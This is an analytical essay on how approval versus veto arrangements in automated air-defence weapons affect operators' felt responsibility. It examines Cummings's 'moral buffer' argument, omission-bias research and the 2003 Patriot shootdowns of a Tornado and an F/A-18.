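# Approving or Vetoing Machine Fire: How Levels of Automation Affect an Operator's Sense of Responsibility

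## Approving, vetoing and the moral buffer

Some weapon systems, particularly in air defence, can pick out a target and work out how to hit it without human help. Some of these fire only if a human operator approves the shot, which engineers call management by consent. Others fire unless the operator stops them in time, which engineers call management by exception. In both cases, the operator can prevent a shot.

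A track appears on an operator's radar display, and the system classifies it as a hostile missile and selects it for engagement. Under approval, the interceptor stays in its launcher until the operator presses a button. Under veto, it launches when a countdown ends unless the operator presses a button. An operator who judges the track correctly and quickly gets the same result either way. But if the track is really a friendly aircraft and the operator hesitates without pressing the button, the system shoots the aircraft down under veto but not under approval.

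Mary Cummings, then an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) that higher levels of automation can weaken a user's sense of responsibility for harm. Vetoing is a higher level of automation than approving. If Cummings is right, an operator who can only veto machine fire may feel less responsible for it than one who must approve it, and may perhaps take less care.

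### The ten levels

The idea of levels of automation comes from underwater robotics. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people control the arms and sensors of remote undersea vehicles, and how that control changes with the degree of automation. They listed ten levels, from the human doing everything to the machine acting alone.

The list that most people quote under those two names is a 2000 revision by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) reprints this version, and the table paraphrases it. The right-hand column adds what the system does by default if the human does nothing, which readers of the list have to infer.

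| Level | What the computer does | If the human does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human decides and acts | No action |
| 2 | Sets out all the options | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | No action |
| 6 | Allows a restricted time for a veto, then acts | The machine acts when the time runs out |
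| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | The machine acts |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | The machine acts |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to | The machine acts |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human | The machine acts |

The default outcome when the human does nothing changes only once on the scale, between levels 5 and 6. Every other step changes how much the computer offers beforehand or how much it reports afterwards. At both levels 5 and 6, the computer selects a single action, and the human can stop it before the computer carries it out. If the human doesn't respond, the computer takes no action at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

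Level 6 also sets a time limit for the veto, and its length matters a good deal. The 2000 version gives the human a "restricted time". *Key Issues in Human Systems Integration* (2020), a set of workshop slides from the Aerospace Corporation, restates the 1978 list so that the computer acts unless the human stops it "within a given amount of time", which could be an hour or three seconds. It is therefore unclear from the slides whether Sheridan and Verplank originally gave the operator ample time. If they did, the 2000 version changed the meaning of the level. An operator with ample time can examine every proposal, so the choice of default hardly matters, but when time is restricted some proposals will go through unexamined. Cummings puts the time for a veto at ten seconds for the Patriot missile system in the Iraq war.

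A system with a deadline still works by approval rather than veto if it acts only when the operator accepts. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) describes a document-sorting tool that proposes merging or splitting groups of documents and gives the user a limited time to accept or decline. The tool makes the change once the user clicks to accept. A weapon could work the same way, with a firing proposal that lapses unless the operator accepts it. The operator would be approving under time pressure, and responding too slowly could mean missing a target.

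An operator who has the authority to veto may still be unable to do so in time, for example if the override takes eight seconds to use and the window is only five. In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, a chapter written for a NATO technical report, Miller (2005) calls the vetoing arrangement "override" and allows that the machine might have to wait for an agreed period before acting. Miller adds that the arrangement does not ensure that the human can step in quickly enough or that the system will be stable afterwards.

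### Four stages, and the human in, on or out of the loop

A single number cannot describe a weapon system, because the machine may do most of one job and little of another. The 2000 revision therefore divided information processing into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Designers can set a level for each. In air defence, sensors acquire information by finding and following aircraft. Analysing it means labelling a track as friend, airliner or missile. Choosing an action means selecting the track for engagement, and carrying it out means launching the interceptor.

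Two systems can both work at level 5, requiring approval before launch, yet involve their operators in the analysis to very different degrees. In one, the operator sees speed, altitude and transponder signals and forms a view before the machine offers its own. In the other, the machine has done all the analysis, and the operator sees a red symbol marked as a missile. The second operator has little means of checking the conclusion before approving it, and an error in the analysis will look like any other threat on the approval screen.

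Debates about weapons often use a shorter vocabulary. A human *in* the loop must authorise each action. A human *on* the loop can only override, and a human *out of* the loop has no part in the action after switching the system on. Roughly, level 5 and everything below it puts the human in the loop, level 6 puts the human on it, and levels 7 to 10 leave the human out. The fit is loose around level 7. An operator who learns of each launch afterwards was out of the loop for that launch, yet may still be able to shut the system down before the next one. Cummings, in the 2014 article, describes a gradual removal from the decision loop as the levels rise, which is probably closer to how real systems vary than three boxes are. (Noel Sharkey's five-level scale, drawn up specifically for weapons, is a separate scheme with its own numbering.)

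### One hundred tracks

This example uses invented numbers to isolate the effect of the default. Suppose that in a busy period a system nominates 100 tracks for engagement, of which 95 are real threats and 5 are mistakes. The operator has time to assess 60% of each kind, or 57 threats and 3 mistakes. The operator never rejects a real threat and recognises 80% of the mistakes assessed, an average of 2.4 per period. The operator gives no response on the other 40 tracks.

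| | Wrong shots expected | Real threats engaged | Real threats left unengaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | 2.6 | 95 | 0 |
| Approval | 0.6 | 57 | 38 |

For *N* nominations, let *e* be the share that are mistakes, *a* the share the operator assesses and *c* the share of assessed mistakes the operator catches. The expected number of wrong shots is *Ne*(1 − *ac*) under veto and *Nea*(1 − *c*) under approval. The difference is *Ne*(1 − *a*), which here is 2 more wrong shots under veto, all from mistaken nominations the operator did not assess. The remaining 0.6, which is the same in both rows, comes from mistakes the operator assessed but misjudged.

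The operator's skill and effort are also the same in both rows. Approval prevents two wrong shots but lets 38 real threats through, a ratio of 19 to 1. That ratio is (1 − *e*)/*e*, so it depends only on how often the machine errs, and it would be 1 to 1 if the machine were wrong half the time. Whether 19 to 1 is acceptable depends on what the tracks are. Approval could easily be the better setting if a wrong shot may bring down an airliner and the threats are cheap drones aimed at an empty runway, but it would be a very bad setting for a ship facing a salvo of anti-ship missiles.

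The default matters only when the operator does not respond. If the operator had time to assess every track, *a* would be 1, and both arrangements would produce one wrong shot and engage all 95 threats. Operators can also cancel out the default. An operator under approval who presses "approve" for every track there was no time to assess will produce 2.6 wrong shots and 95 engagements, the same figures as for veto. An operator under veto who blocks every unassessed track will likewise reproduce the figures for approval. Predicting how a system will perform therefore requires knowing what its operators do when they run out of time, as well as whether it uses approval or veto.

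The example assumes that the operator's attention falls evenly on good and bad nominations, which is pessimistic for a well-designed display. If the system flagged low-confidence nominations and the operator looked at those first, all five mistakes might be among the 60 tracks assessed. Each arrangement would then yield one wrong shot, but approval would still leave 40 threats unengaged. This sorting removes most of the case for approval, but it works only if the low-confidence nominations are also the mistaken ones. The operator would still reach a high-confidence misclassification last.

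### The moral buffer

Cummings uses the term "moral buffer" for the distance that an interface or automated recommendation creates between people and their acts, which lets people detach themselves morally from them. This differs from what the psychologist Albert Bandura calls moral disengagement, in which people suspend their self-censure to do something reprehensible. Cummings thinks a moral buffer can lead to moral disengagement.

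To test whether a veto acts as such a buffer, one has to keep apart four things that ordinary speech calls responsibility.

*Felt responsibility* is how morally responsible a person believes they are for an outcome. The *sense of agency* is the experience of causing an event through one's actions. It need not involve moral judgement, as when someone flicks a light switch. *Causal contribution* is how much the person's input actually changes the outcome. *Accountability* is the duty to explain one's conduct to others and bear consequences for it.

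Causal contribution, sense of agency, felt responsibility and accountability can differ for the same shot. Under veto, the system fired two mistaken shots while the operator was busy elsewhere. It would have fired them with no operator present, so the operator did not causally contribute to them. The operator pressed nothing and probably had little sense of agency. The operator could still feel heavily responsible, since people on watch do blame themselves for what they failed to see. An inquiry might well hold the operator to account, because stopping such shots was the operator's job.

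Comparing the operator with an empty chair gives odd results for misjudgements too. An operator who examines a friendly aircraft, mistakes it for a missile and approves the shot has caused the shot. An operator who makes the same mistake under veto does nothing, so the outcome is the same as if nobody had been there. Over the whole busy period, the approving operator causes about 57.6 shots that would not otherwise have happened, and the vetoing operator prevents 2.4. Most people would hesitate to say that the vetoing operator is therefore less to blame for the aircraft they misjudged. An operator's blame can differ from their causal contribution even when that contribution is measured exactly.

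Cummings's wording tends to blur the difference between feeling responsible and being accountable. In the 2006 article, Cummings writes that automated tools can lead operators to "relinquish a sense of responsibility and subsequently accountability". If accountability means answering to a commander or a court, operators can't relinquish it, since one who feels no responsibility may still face a court martial. The sentence makes better sense if "accountability" means the operator's own expectation of being held to account, which is also a feeling.

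The claim about veto also has three parts that need separate evidence. The first is that the default changes, which is true by definition and can be checked in a manual or wiring diagram. The second is that operators feel less responsible under veto than they would under approval, or less like the author of the shot. The third is that this feeling changes their conduct, so that they check fewer tracks, check them less well, or let doubtful shots go ahead.

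Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from inaction less severely than equal harm from action. It could plausibly make operators with a veto feel less responsible for a wrong shot, since their part in it is inaction. But they also know that a shot is coming and have a button that would stop it, so letting the countdown run may feel like a decision. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question.

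An operator's sense of responsibility may not determine their conduct either. People can feel detached and still follow procedure. They can also grow careless while still feeling responsible, through fatigue or through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary information. This bias can affect both operators who approve fire and those who veto it.

In the example of 100 tracks, there are 0.6 wrong shots under approval and 2.6 under veto when the operator behaves the same way in both. Now suppose that a moral buffer exists and leads the vetoing operator to assess only 40% of the tracks instead of 60%. Wrong shots under veto rise to 3.4, which is 2.8 more than under approval. The default accounts for 2.0 of that difference, and the operator's assessing fewer tracks accounts for 0.8. A record of incidents would show only the total. Someone who found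 that veto systems shoot down more friendly aircraft, and concluded that their operators must feel less responsible, would be attributing to psychology a difference that comes mostly from the default.

### What is left of the levels

The claim that higher levels of automation weaken responsibility assumes that "higher level" has a definite meaning. Many specialists, including Cummings, doubt that it does. At a workshop on unmanned aircraft, recorded in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), Cummings called levels of automation frustrating to teach because students who hear of a level five set out to design to that level. In practice, a single mission uses several levels, which change with the task and the phase of flight. The 2014 article is less critical, describing the levels as imperfect and never meant as rigid design criteria, but useful because they gave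 engineers a language for comparing designs.

Sheridan, who had helped to create the scale, came to a similar view. Canellas and Haga (2020) report that he explained forty years later that the levels were never intended as "a prescription for designing automation". Jamieson and Skraaning, and separately Johnson and colleagues, raised the more damaging objection that a level number is a poor predictor of how people and machines perform together. If two systems at the same level can perform quite differently, a finding about "high automation" in one may not apply to the other.

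In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman called the scale "mind-limiting" because it has only one dimension, so that more automation always means less human control. He proposed separate axes for the two and urged designers to aim for high levels of both. By this reasoning, a weapons operator with a veto, ample time to use it and a clear display might have more control than one who approves red symbols at speed.

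EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes a journal issue whose lead paper, by David Kaber, lists among the standing criticisms of levels of automation that they "do not identify responsibility for system outcomes". That criticism is correct in the sense that a level describes who may do what and when but does not establish blame or guilt. For the moral buffer, any link between level and felt responsibility therefore has to be shown through measurements of people.

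Some researchers still defend the levels, and others use them to classify their material in fields unrelated to weapons. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others would address some of Kaber's concerns about its usefulness in design. In *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, an interview study, some participants wanted a robot that makes suggestions but never acts without consent, which the study classes as level 5. The 2025 review of visual analytics found only five of the ten levels in the systems it covered, which suggests that the finer distinctions match little of what people build.

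The distinction between approval and veto survives most of this criticism because it does not depend on the numbered scale. Whether the weapon fires when the operator does nothing is a fact about the system. Miller's scheme, which predates the exchange over Kaber's paper, keeps the distinction but replaces the ten levels with seven kinds of authority. Two of these are approval, where the machine cannot proceed until the human agrees, and override, where it proceeds unless the human intervenes.

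Miller also shows where the distinction between approving and vetoing can mislead. Besides authority, Miller's scheme covers how large a task the human has handed over and how many resources the machine may commit to it. An operator may approve one shot at one track, or may approve the defence of a whole sector for the next ten minutes, leaving the machine to pick the targets and fire as many interceptors as it needs. In the second case, the operator has approved a plan and is in much the same position for each shot as someone with a veto, or a weaker one if the plan cannot be halted.

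Many studies of automation compare a "low" level with a "high" one, but the levels may differ in how much the machine suggests, how much it reports, or how large a task it takes on. Such a study compares approving with vetoing only if the operator's silence has a different effect at each level. Otherwise, it may still reveal something about how automation affects what operators feel.

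## Cummings's argument that automation moves responsibility to the machine

Most of Cummings's argument for the moral buffer concerns automation in general rather than the veto. It first appeared in *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004), which covers weapons that need a human only when their goal has to change, and swarms, which take human decision makers further out of the loop. The 2006 article extends the argument to any decision-support system that could harm people, including medical ones. In both papers, Cummings relies on other people's research.

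Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A computer interface can make harm feel remote, and can lead users to see the machine as an authority, an agent or a member of their group.
2. People who see harm as remote, or as partly someone else's doing, feel less responsible for it.
3. These effects grow as the machine takes over more of the decision.
4. People who feel less responsible, or less answerable, decide with less care.
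5. Automating weapon control can therefore make operators feel less responsible and take less care, and more so at higher levels of automation.

Cummings concludes cautiously that "the possibility exists" of a moral buffer. That is hard to deny, but a weapons designer needs to know more specifically whether the third premise holds when a system changes only from requiring the operator's approval to allowing a veto, while the display, the target and the time available stay the same.

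### Physical and emotional distance

Cummings writes the most about distance. Dave Grossman, a military historian and psychologist whom she cites, argues that resistance to killing falls as range grows, from hand-to-hand fighting to bombing and artillery. He reports virtually no refusals to fire from long range. Grossman also describes a mechanical form of emotional distance, in which a video screen or thermal sight separates the shooter from the person shot. Cummings thinks that weapons with game-like controls combine physical and emotional distance. She shows a military planning tool in which a cheerful cartoon dog offers help, and she thinks the dog could add to planners' detachment from the deaths they are planning.

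Cummings's experimental evidence comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience studies of the early 1960s. An experimenter told each subject to give another person, the "learner", stronger and stronger electric shocks for mistakes in a memory test. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. By Cummings's account, 70% of subjects refused when they could see the learner, and only 35% when the learner was out of sight. The 70% figure needs correcting, because Milgram's own book reports that 60% refused when the learner was in the same room, and 70% refused in a version where subjects had to force the learner's hand onto a shock plate. With either figure, subjects were much more likely to refuse when they were close to the learner.

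Milgram was measuring obedience, though, and he did not vary what happened if the subject did nothing. Whether the learner was remote or visible, a shock came only if the subject pressed a switch, just as a weapon that needs approval fires only if the operator consents. About two-thirds of subjects with a remote learner kept pressing to the end, which suggests that requiring a button press is weak protection when an authority wants the button pressed. To resemble a veto, the experiment would have needed shocks that came automatically unless the subject stopped them.

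An air-defence operator sees the same symbol on a screen whether the task is to approve fire or to veto it. Distance from the target may weaken the operator's sense of responsibility in both cases, but it can't explain a difference between them. That effect may not be reliable either. According to *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on crisis-management technology, research on drone operators challenges the idea that physical distance brings moral detachment. Operators can feel remorse even when they have broken no procedure and nobody has formally held them responsible.

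### The machine as authority, agent and group member

Cummings suggests that responsibility may also shift because operators come to treat the machine as a legitimate authority, and supports this with two warnings from Thomas Sheridan, who helped to create the ten levels. In 1983, Sheridan and two colleagues wrote that users may feel that the machine is "in complete control" and disclaim accountability for errors. In 1996, Sheridan worried about people "blissfully trusting the technology" and abandoning responsibility for their own actions. These are an expert's fears rather than measurements, and the 1996 chapter has "Speculations" in its title. As Cummings reports it, the 1983 warning applied even to machines that only process information. If users already disclaim accountability with those machines, moving from approval to veto may make little further difference.

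People may also treat the machine as an agent with a will of its own. Cummings cites work by Sarter and Woods on airline cockpits, where pilots ask about the flight automation, "What is it doing?" and "Why did it do that?" Sarter and Woods linked this to "low observability", which arises when a system can act without human intervention and gives its operator little feedback. Here the argument does apply differently to veto and approval, because under approval the machine never fires without being told to. But the effect also depends on poor feedback, and a weapon that announces its target and counts down to launch gives its operator quite a lot of feedback.

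Cummings's claim about blame relies on interviews with 29 male computer science undergraduates. In *It's the Computer's Fault*, Friedman and Millett (1995) asked them what computers are capable of, and then about two mishaps. In one, a computer error made a radiation system overdose a cancer patient, and in the other, a recruitment system rejected a qualified worker. Most of the students (79%) thought that computers make decisions, and 45% thought that they have intentions. On average, 21% (about six students) blamed the computer for the error.

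Each mishap came in three versions: one with no human involved, one with a low-ranking operator who had little expertise (an orderly, in the hospital story), and one with a senior expert overseeing the system. This is the closest the study came to varying the level of automation. The students' readiness to blame the computer did not differ significantly between versions, but only about six people blamed it, so any difference that wasn't very large could have gone undetected.

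The students' reasons also weaken the support for a moral buffer. Of their reasons for blaming the computer, 96% were that it had taken part in the events that led to the harm, while 80% of their reasons for blaming people were that the person had fallen short of a reasonable standard, for example through negligence. Most of those who blamed the computer therefore seem to have meant that it helped cause the harm, which is compatible with blaming the operator too. The students were also judging strangers in a story, and operators may feel differently about their own shots.

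Cummings also suggests that operators share responsibility with a machine as they would with a group. "Social loafing" is the tendency to put less effort into a task when working collectively. Cummings thinks the computer probably becomes another member of the group, and people can offload responsibility onto it, but says that this needs much more research.

Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes a flight simulation experiment in which 80 students tracked a moving target while also watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that told them when to respond. They knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students using it followed 3.92 of these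 on average. Cummings, citing what appears to be the same experiment, writes that subjects "almost always" followed incorrect directives. All but one student followed at least one wrong instruction, but on average they followed about two-thirds of them.

Skitka then asked the students whether the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Those who agreed more strongly made more errors of both kinds. This fits Cummings's argument, though students who had relied heavily on the aid may have been describing what they did. The question was also about responsibility for watching the instruments, which is very different from moral responsibility for a death.

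In another of Skitka's experiments, adding a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error. This result gives little reason to hope that a second operator will catch the machine's mistakes. But it also doesn't support Cummings's advice to involve as few people as possible in a decision, because the extra person did no harm.

### APACHE and the recommendation that becomes a default

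In Cummings's hospital example, a recommendation could become a default without any change to the software. Hospitals use the Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation (APACHE) scoring system to determine when further treatment would be futile. It predicts well for groups but not for individuals. If 100 patients have scores that accurately imply a 95% risk of death, about 95 will die, but the scores don't identify which patients will survive.

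APACHE's designers recommended that doctors considering withdrawing life support only consult it, and not use it as a "closed loop" in which the score alone determines the decision. Cummings worries that after it has been right for a long time, overworked staff may come to rely on it, so that its advice becomes a rule of thumb and then the hospital's default. A doctor who switches off life support could then think of the decision as the computer's.

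Cummings presents this as a possibility and gives no case where it happened. It is still her most useful example for weapons, because APACHE can't switch anything off. On the ten-level scale, it only makes suggestions, and a person has to act before anything happens. The default Cummings describes is a habit among the staff, in which agreeing with the score takes hardly any thought but disagreeing means speaking up.

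Operators who must approve every shot could form the same habit. After a thousand correct nominations, pressing "approve" may take no more thought than letting a countdown run. Requiring approval could then let through as many wrong shots as allowing a veto, as in the example of 100 tracks. If Cummings is right about APACHE, the example counts against relying on approval as a safeguard, at least with a machine that is usually right.

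### Moral disengagement

Cummings's account of how moral buffers form overlaps with Albert Bandura's account of how people disengage from their own moral standards. Bandura argues that people who do harm may give it a milder name, pass responsibility to an authority, spread responsibility across a group, or avoid thinking about the consequences. Cummings calls the military term "distant punishment" a euphemistic form of moral buffering.

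Unlike moral disengagement, a moral buffer could affect an operator who has no wish to excuse anything. This matters in air defence because many errors there are honest. An operator who mistakes an airliner for a missile doesn't know there are passengers, so has no guilt about them to suppress. Moral disengagement might explain how the operator comes to terms with the shot later, but it explains little else about it. A buffer could contribute to the shot beforehand by making the operator less inclined to check the track. Researchers could test for a buffer by changing the interface, keeping the people and the task the same, and asking how responsible the operators feel. To show that a buffer leads to moral disengagement, as Cummings thinks it can, they would also need evidence that operators who feel less responsible go on to accept shots they would otherwise think wrong.

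### Accountability and checking

If people decide carelessly when they feel less answerable, making them more answerable should make them more careful. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 2000 with another flight simulation. As Cummings reports, subjects who had to justify their strategies and outcomes missed fewer events, followed fewer wrong instructions and performed better overall. This supports the fourth premise, but it does not show that automation had lowered anyone's sense of responsibility. The experiment also did not compare a machine that needs consent to act with one that acts without it.

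Professionals may respond differently from students. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied airline pilots used to computerised cockpits and found that imposing accountability on them did not significantly affect their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable, however, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Perhaps professional pilots expect to answer for their mistakes whatever an experimenter tells them. Military operators, who may face an inquiry or a court martial, are probably more like pilots than students. If so, reminding them that they are accountable would achieve little, though their own sense of accountability could still matter. The study found only a correlation between feeling accountable and performing better, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more.

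*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* is the accountability study closest to a weapon operator's work. In the study, 52 undergraduates did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Those with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among participants held accountable. The study varied reliability and accountability, but not the default.

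### Omission bias and the pull of defaults

Little of this is a reason to expect operators to feel less responsible under veto than under approval. The strongest reason comes from research on omission bias, which Cummings does not cite in the 2006 article.

In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) gave 57 students stories in which a person brings about harm either by acting or by staying silent. In one story, John, a club tennis player, is due to play the professional Ivan Lendl in a final. At dinner the night before, John knows that Ivan is allergic to the cayenne pepper in the house salad dressing. In one ending John recommends the dressing, and in another Ivan orders it unprompted and John says nothing. In both endings John wants Ivan to fall ill, and Ivan does. The students rated John's morality on a scale from 0 (not immoral at all) to −100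 and explained their ratings in writing. Across the experiments, people often rated harmful omissions as less immoral than equally harmful acts, and those who did tended to say that omissions do not cause the outcome.

In further experiments, Spranca and colleagues found that omissions seemed less bad when the person had not physically moved, when the harm had another obvious cause, and when it would have happened even if the person had been absent or unaware. An operator who does not veto a mistaken shot has all three excuses, while one who approves it can only point to the machine's nomination as another cause.

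The original finding held up in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020), a preregistered replication of the first experiment with 313 Americans recruited online. Each participant saw only one version of a story, because critics had suspected that omission bias depends on comparing the versions side by side. Participants who read about a harmful act rated it 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations more immoral than others rated the omission, and assigned 0.40 to 0.53 standard deviations more responsibility for it. If ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.45 means that someone judging the act would be harsher than someone judging the omission about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. This is the only replication listed under *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* in FORRT's database of repeated studies.

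Other studies of how people judge strangers have found the same pattern. In *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, participants rated omissions as less wrong than acts for eleven of twelve kinds of offence. For euthanasia, their average prison sentence was 15 months for the act and 10 for the omission. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis of 21 samples, found an overall effect of 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77), with some indication of publication bias. The effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions.

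The evidence about decisions, which determine whether operators let doubtful shots go ahead, is more disputed. Much of it comes from vaccination studies, in which parents seemed to prefer risking death from a disease to risking death from the vaccine. Jamison and colleagues recount Connolly and Reb's objection that these studies required complicated trade-offs between probabilities. *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall* used concrete symptoms instead. Participants rated the same conditions as equally severe whether the researchers described them as symptoms of disease or as side effects of a vaccine.

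*Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* describes three experiments on sharing money that come closer to the choice between approval and veto. People chose between a selfish and a fair split with another participant, one of which was already ticked. The researchers varied whether people could get the ticked split by doing nothing or had to act. If inaction makes selfishness easier to excuse, people should accept a selfish default more readily when they can do so without acting. The researchers found no statistically significant difference. A ticked box may still influence people, as research on defaults generally finds, but being able to accept it passively did not seem to increase that influence. Only money was at stake, and the result concerns what people chose rather than how responsible they felt.

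### The duty to stop errors

An operator with a veto has the job of stopping wrong shots, whereas John had no job that required him to protect Ivan. This difference may change how staying silent feels. Few people would accept "I didn't do anything" as an excuse from a lifeguard who watched a swimmer drown. An operator who lets the countdown run on a friendly aircraft has also failed at the job, and may feel that failure as a breach of duty.

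A duty to act could affect an operator's choice as well as their sense of responsibility. *The omission strategy* separates people's own choices from their judgements of others, and proposes that the judgements explain the choices. On one reading, people prefer not to act because they expect others to condemn them less for it. If so, an operator who expects an inquiry to condemn inaction would have little reason to prefer it.

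One of Skitka's scenario studies also suggests that people in a supervisory role may lean towards intervening. She asked 61 students to imagine supervising a shift at a nuclear power plant where the computer and the gauges disagreed about whether the reactor was overheating. The students tended to side with whichever source indicated that a shutdown was needed, especially when failing to shut down could release radiation. Shutting down a reactor resembles a veto in that a person steps in to stop a dangerous process. But the worst result of a needless shutdown was a power cut, whereas an operator who stops a correct shot may let a missile through.

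Contrary to their prediction, Jamison and colleagues also found that participants associated more regret with omissions than with acts, by 0.19 to 0.26 standard deviations, which seems to favour the duty argument. However, the characters in these stories meant to do harm, and participants who saw more intent in a character's behaviour also expected that character to feel less regret. The result may therefore reflect a belief that people who deliberately harm others don't feel sorry about it, which has no bearing on an operator who makes an honest mistake.

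Cummings's papers offer a plausible hypothesis supported by analogies, but they can't establish whether omission bias or the duty to intervene has more influence on an operator who has a veto. Neither Cummings's work nor the experiments behind the 2006 article compared approval with veto by changing only what happens when the operator does nothing.

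## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Cummings's example of a veto failing in war is Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system. Cummings writes that operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's choice. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three aircrew. Between the two shootdowns, a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it. Cummings dates the shootdowns to 2004, when the British and American militaries published their findings.

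The wrong year matters little, but the operator's veto is central to Cummings's argument, and it fits neither shootdown well. The Patriot operators who killed the Tornado's crew probably chose to fire. The officer whose order led to the loss of the F/A-18 may not have known that the order would launch a missile.

### How Patriot classifies a track and when it fires

Two soldiers run a Patriot battery's engagements from a truck-mounted control station, each with a radar screen. The radar tracks objects in the air, and the computer classifies each one and displays it as a symbol. To identify hostile missiles, the computer compares each object's flight profile with stored criteria. It also checks whether the object answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. A friendly aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and an encrypted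 one, Mode 4. Neither a missile nor a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder sends a reply.

Operators can check the data behind a symbol if they have time. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), by a Dallas television reporter who travelled with a Patriot battalion before and during the invasion, describes how an operator selects a track with a joystick and can press a tab to see whether it is flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. A battery also normally exchanges data with a battalion command post, which has a wider view of the airspace and can give orders.

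*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes that govern whether a hostile symbol leads to a launch. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if the operator approves. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator vetoes the engagement. The operator can also abort an interceptor in flight. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, thinks the main problem with automatic mode is that it is nearly all-or-nothing, giving operators few chances to influence an engagement once it is on.

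Patriot's designers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower and more crowded airspace, where misidentification is much more likely. When the Army introduced it in 1984, official guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missile engagements are too fast and complex for a human to take part in each step. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reports that Patriots engaged ballistic missiles in a "fully automatic, operator-monitored mode" in both wars with Iraq.

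In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which suggests that crews could set the mode separately for different threats. A battery that would fire by itself at a ballistic missile may still have needed an operator's approval to fire at anything else, including the Tornado, which the computer did not classify as a ballistic missile.

### The Tornado

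The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. At 2:48 a.m. local time, it had just begun its descent and was at 17,938 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. (It was still 22 March in Britain, so some accounts give that date.)

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the fullest official account, summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming directly towards them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. Their rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they launched. The board found that the crew had about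 one minute to decide. It thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado once its flight path changed.

The summary does not name the mode, but the board's point about waiting makes most sense if someone had to fire the missile, because in automatic mode the system would have fired while the crew waited. On the British account, then, the crew approved the shot, and the Tornado would probably have landed safely if nobody in the control station had acted. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister's statement to Parliament, likewise attributes the shootdown to the battery's misidentification of the aircraft while it was following its self-defence rules, and does not mention a mode.

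American accounts are more compatible with an automatic launch. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operating protocol in the war as "largely automatic". Hawley writes that after the Tornado's loss, commanders found a way for batteries to remain in automatic mode without firing at once, which implies they had been in it before. According to CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?*, operators facing a ballistic missile symbol had only seconds to override the machine or let it fire. But these accounts all describe Patriot in general, and its main job in Iraq was stopping ballistic missiles. None of them describes the launch at the Tornado as automatic.

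Some of the confusion may come from the word "autonomous". FlightGlobal reported that the battery was in "autonomous mode", which sounds like a weapon that fires by itself, but in the British summary the term means that the battery had no direct link to its battalion. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The evidence that the crew decided to fire is therefore better than the evidence for an automatic launch, though a published record of the switch settings could still overturn that conclusion.

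### The F-16

Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* carried a US Central Command statement on the next incident. On Monday 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody. The Fox report gives only the day of the week. CBS News dates the incident to 25 March but also places it nine days before the F/A-18's last flight on 2 April, which gives the 24th.

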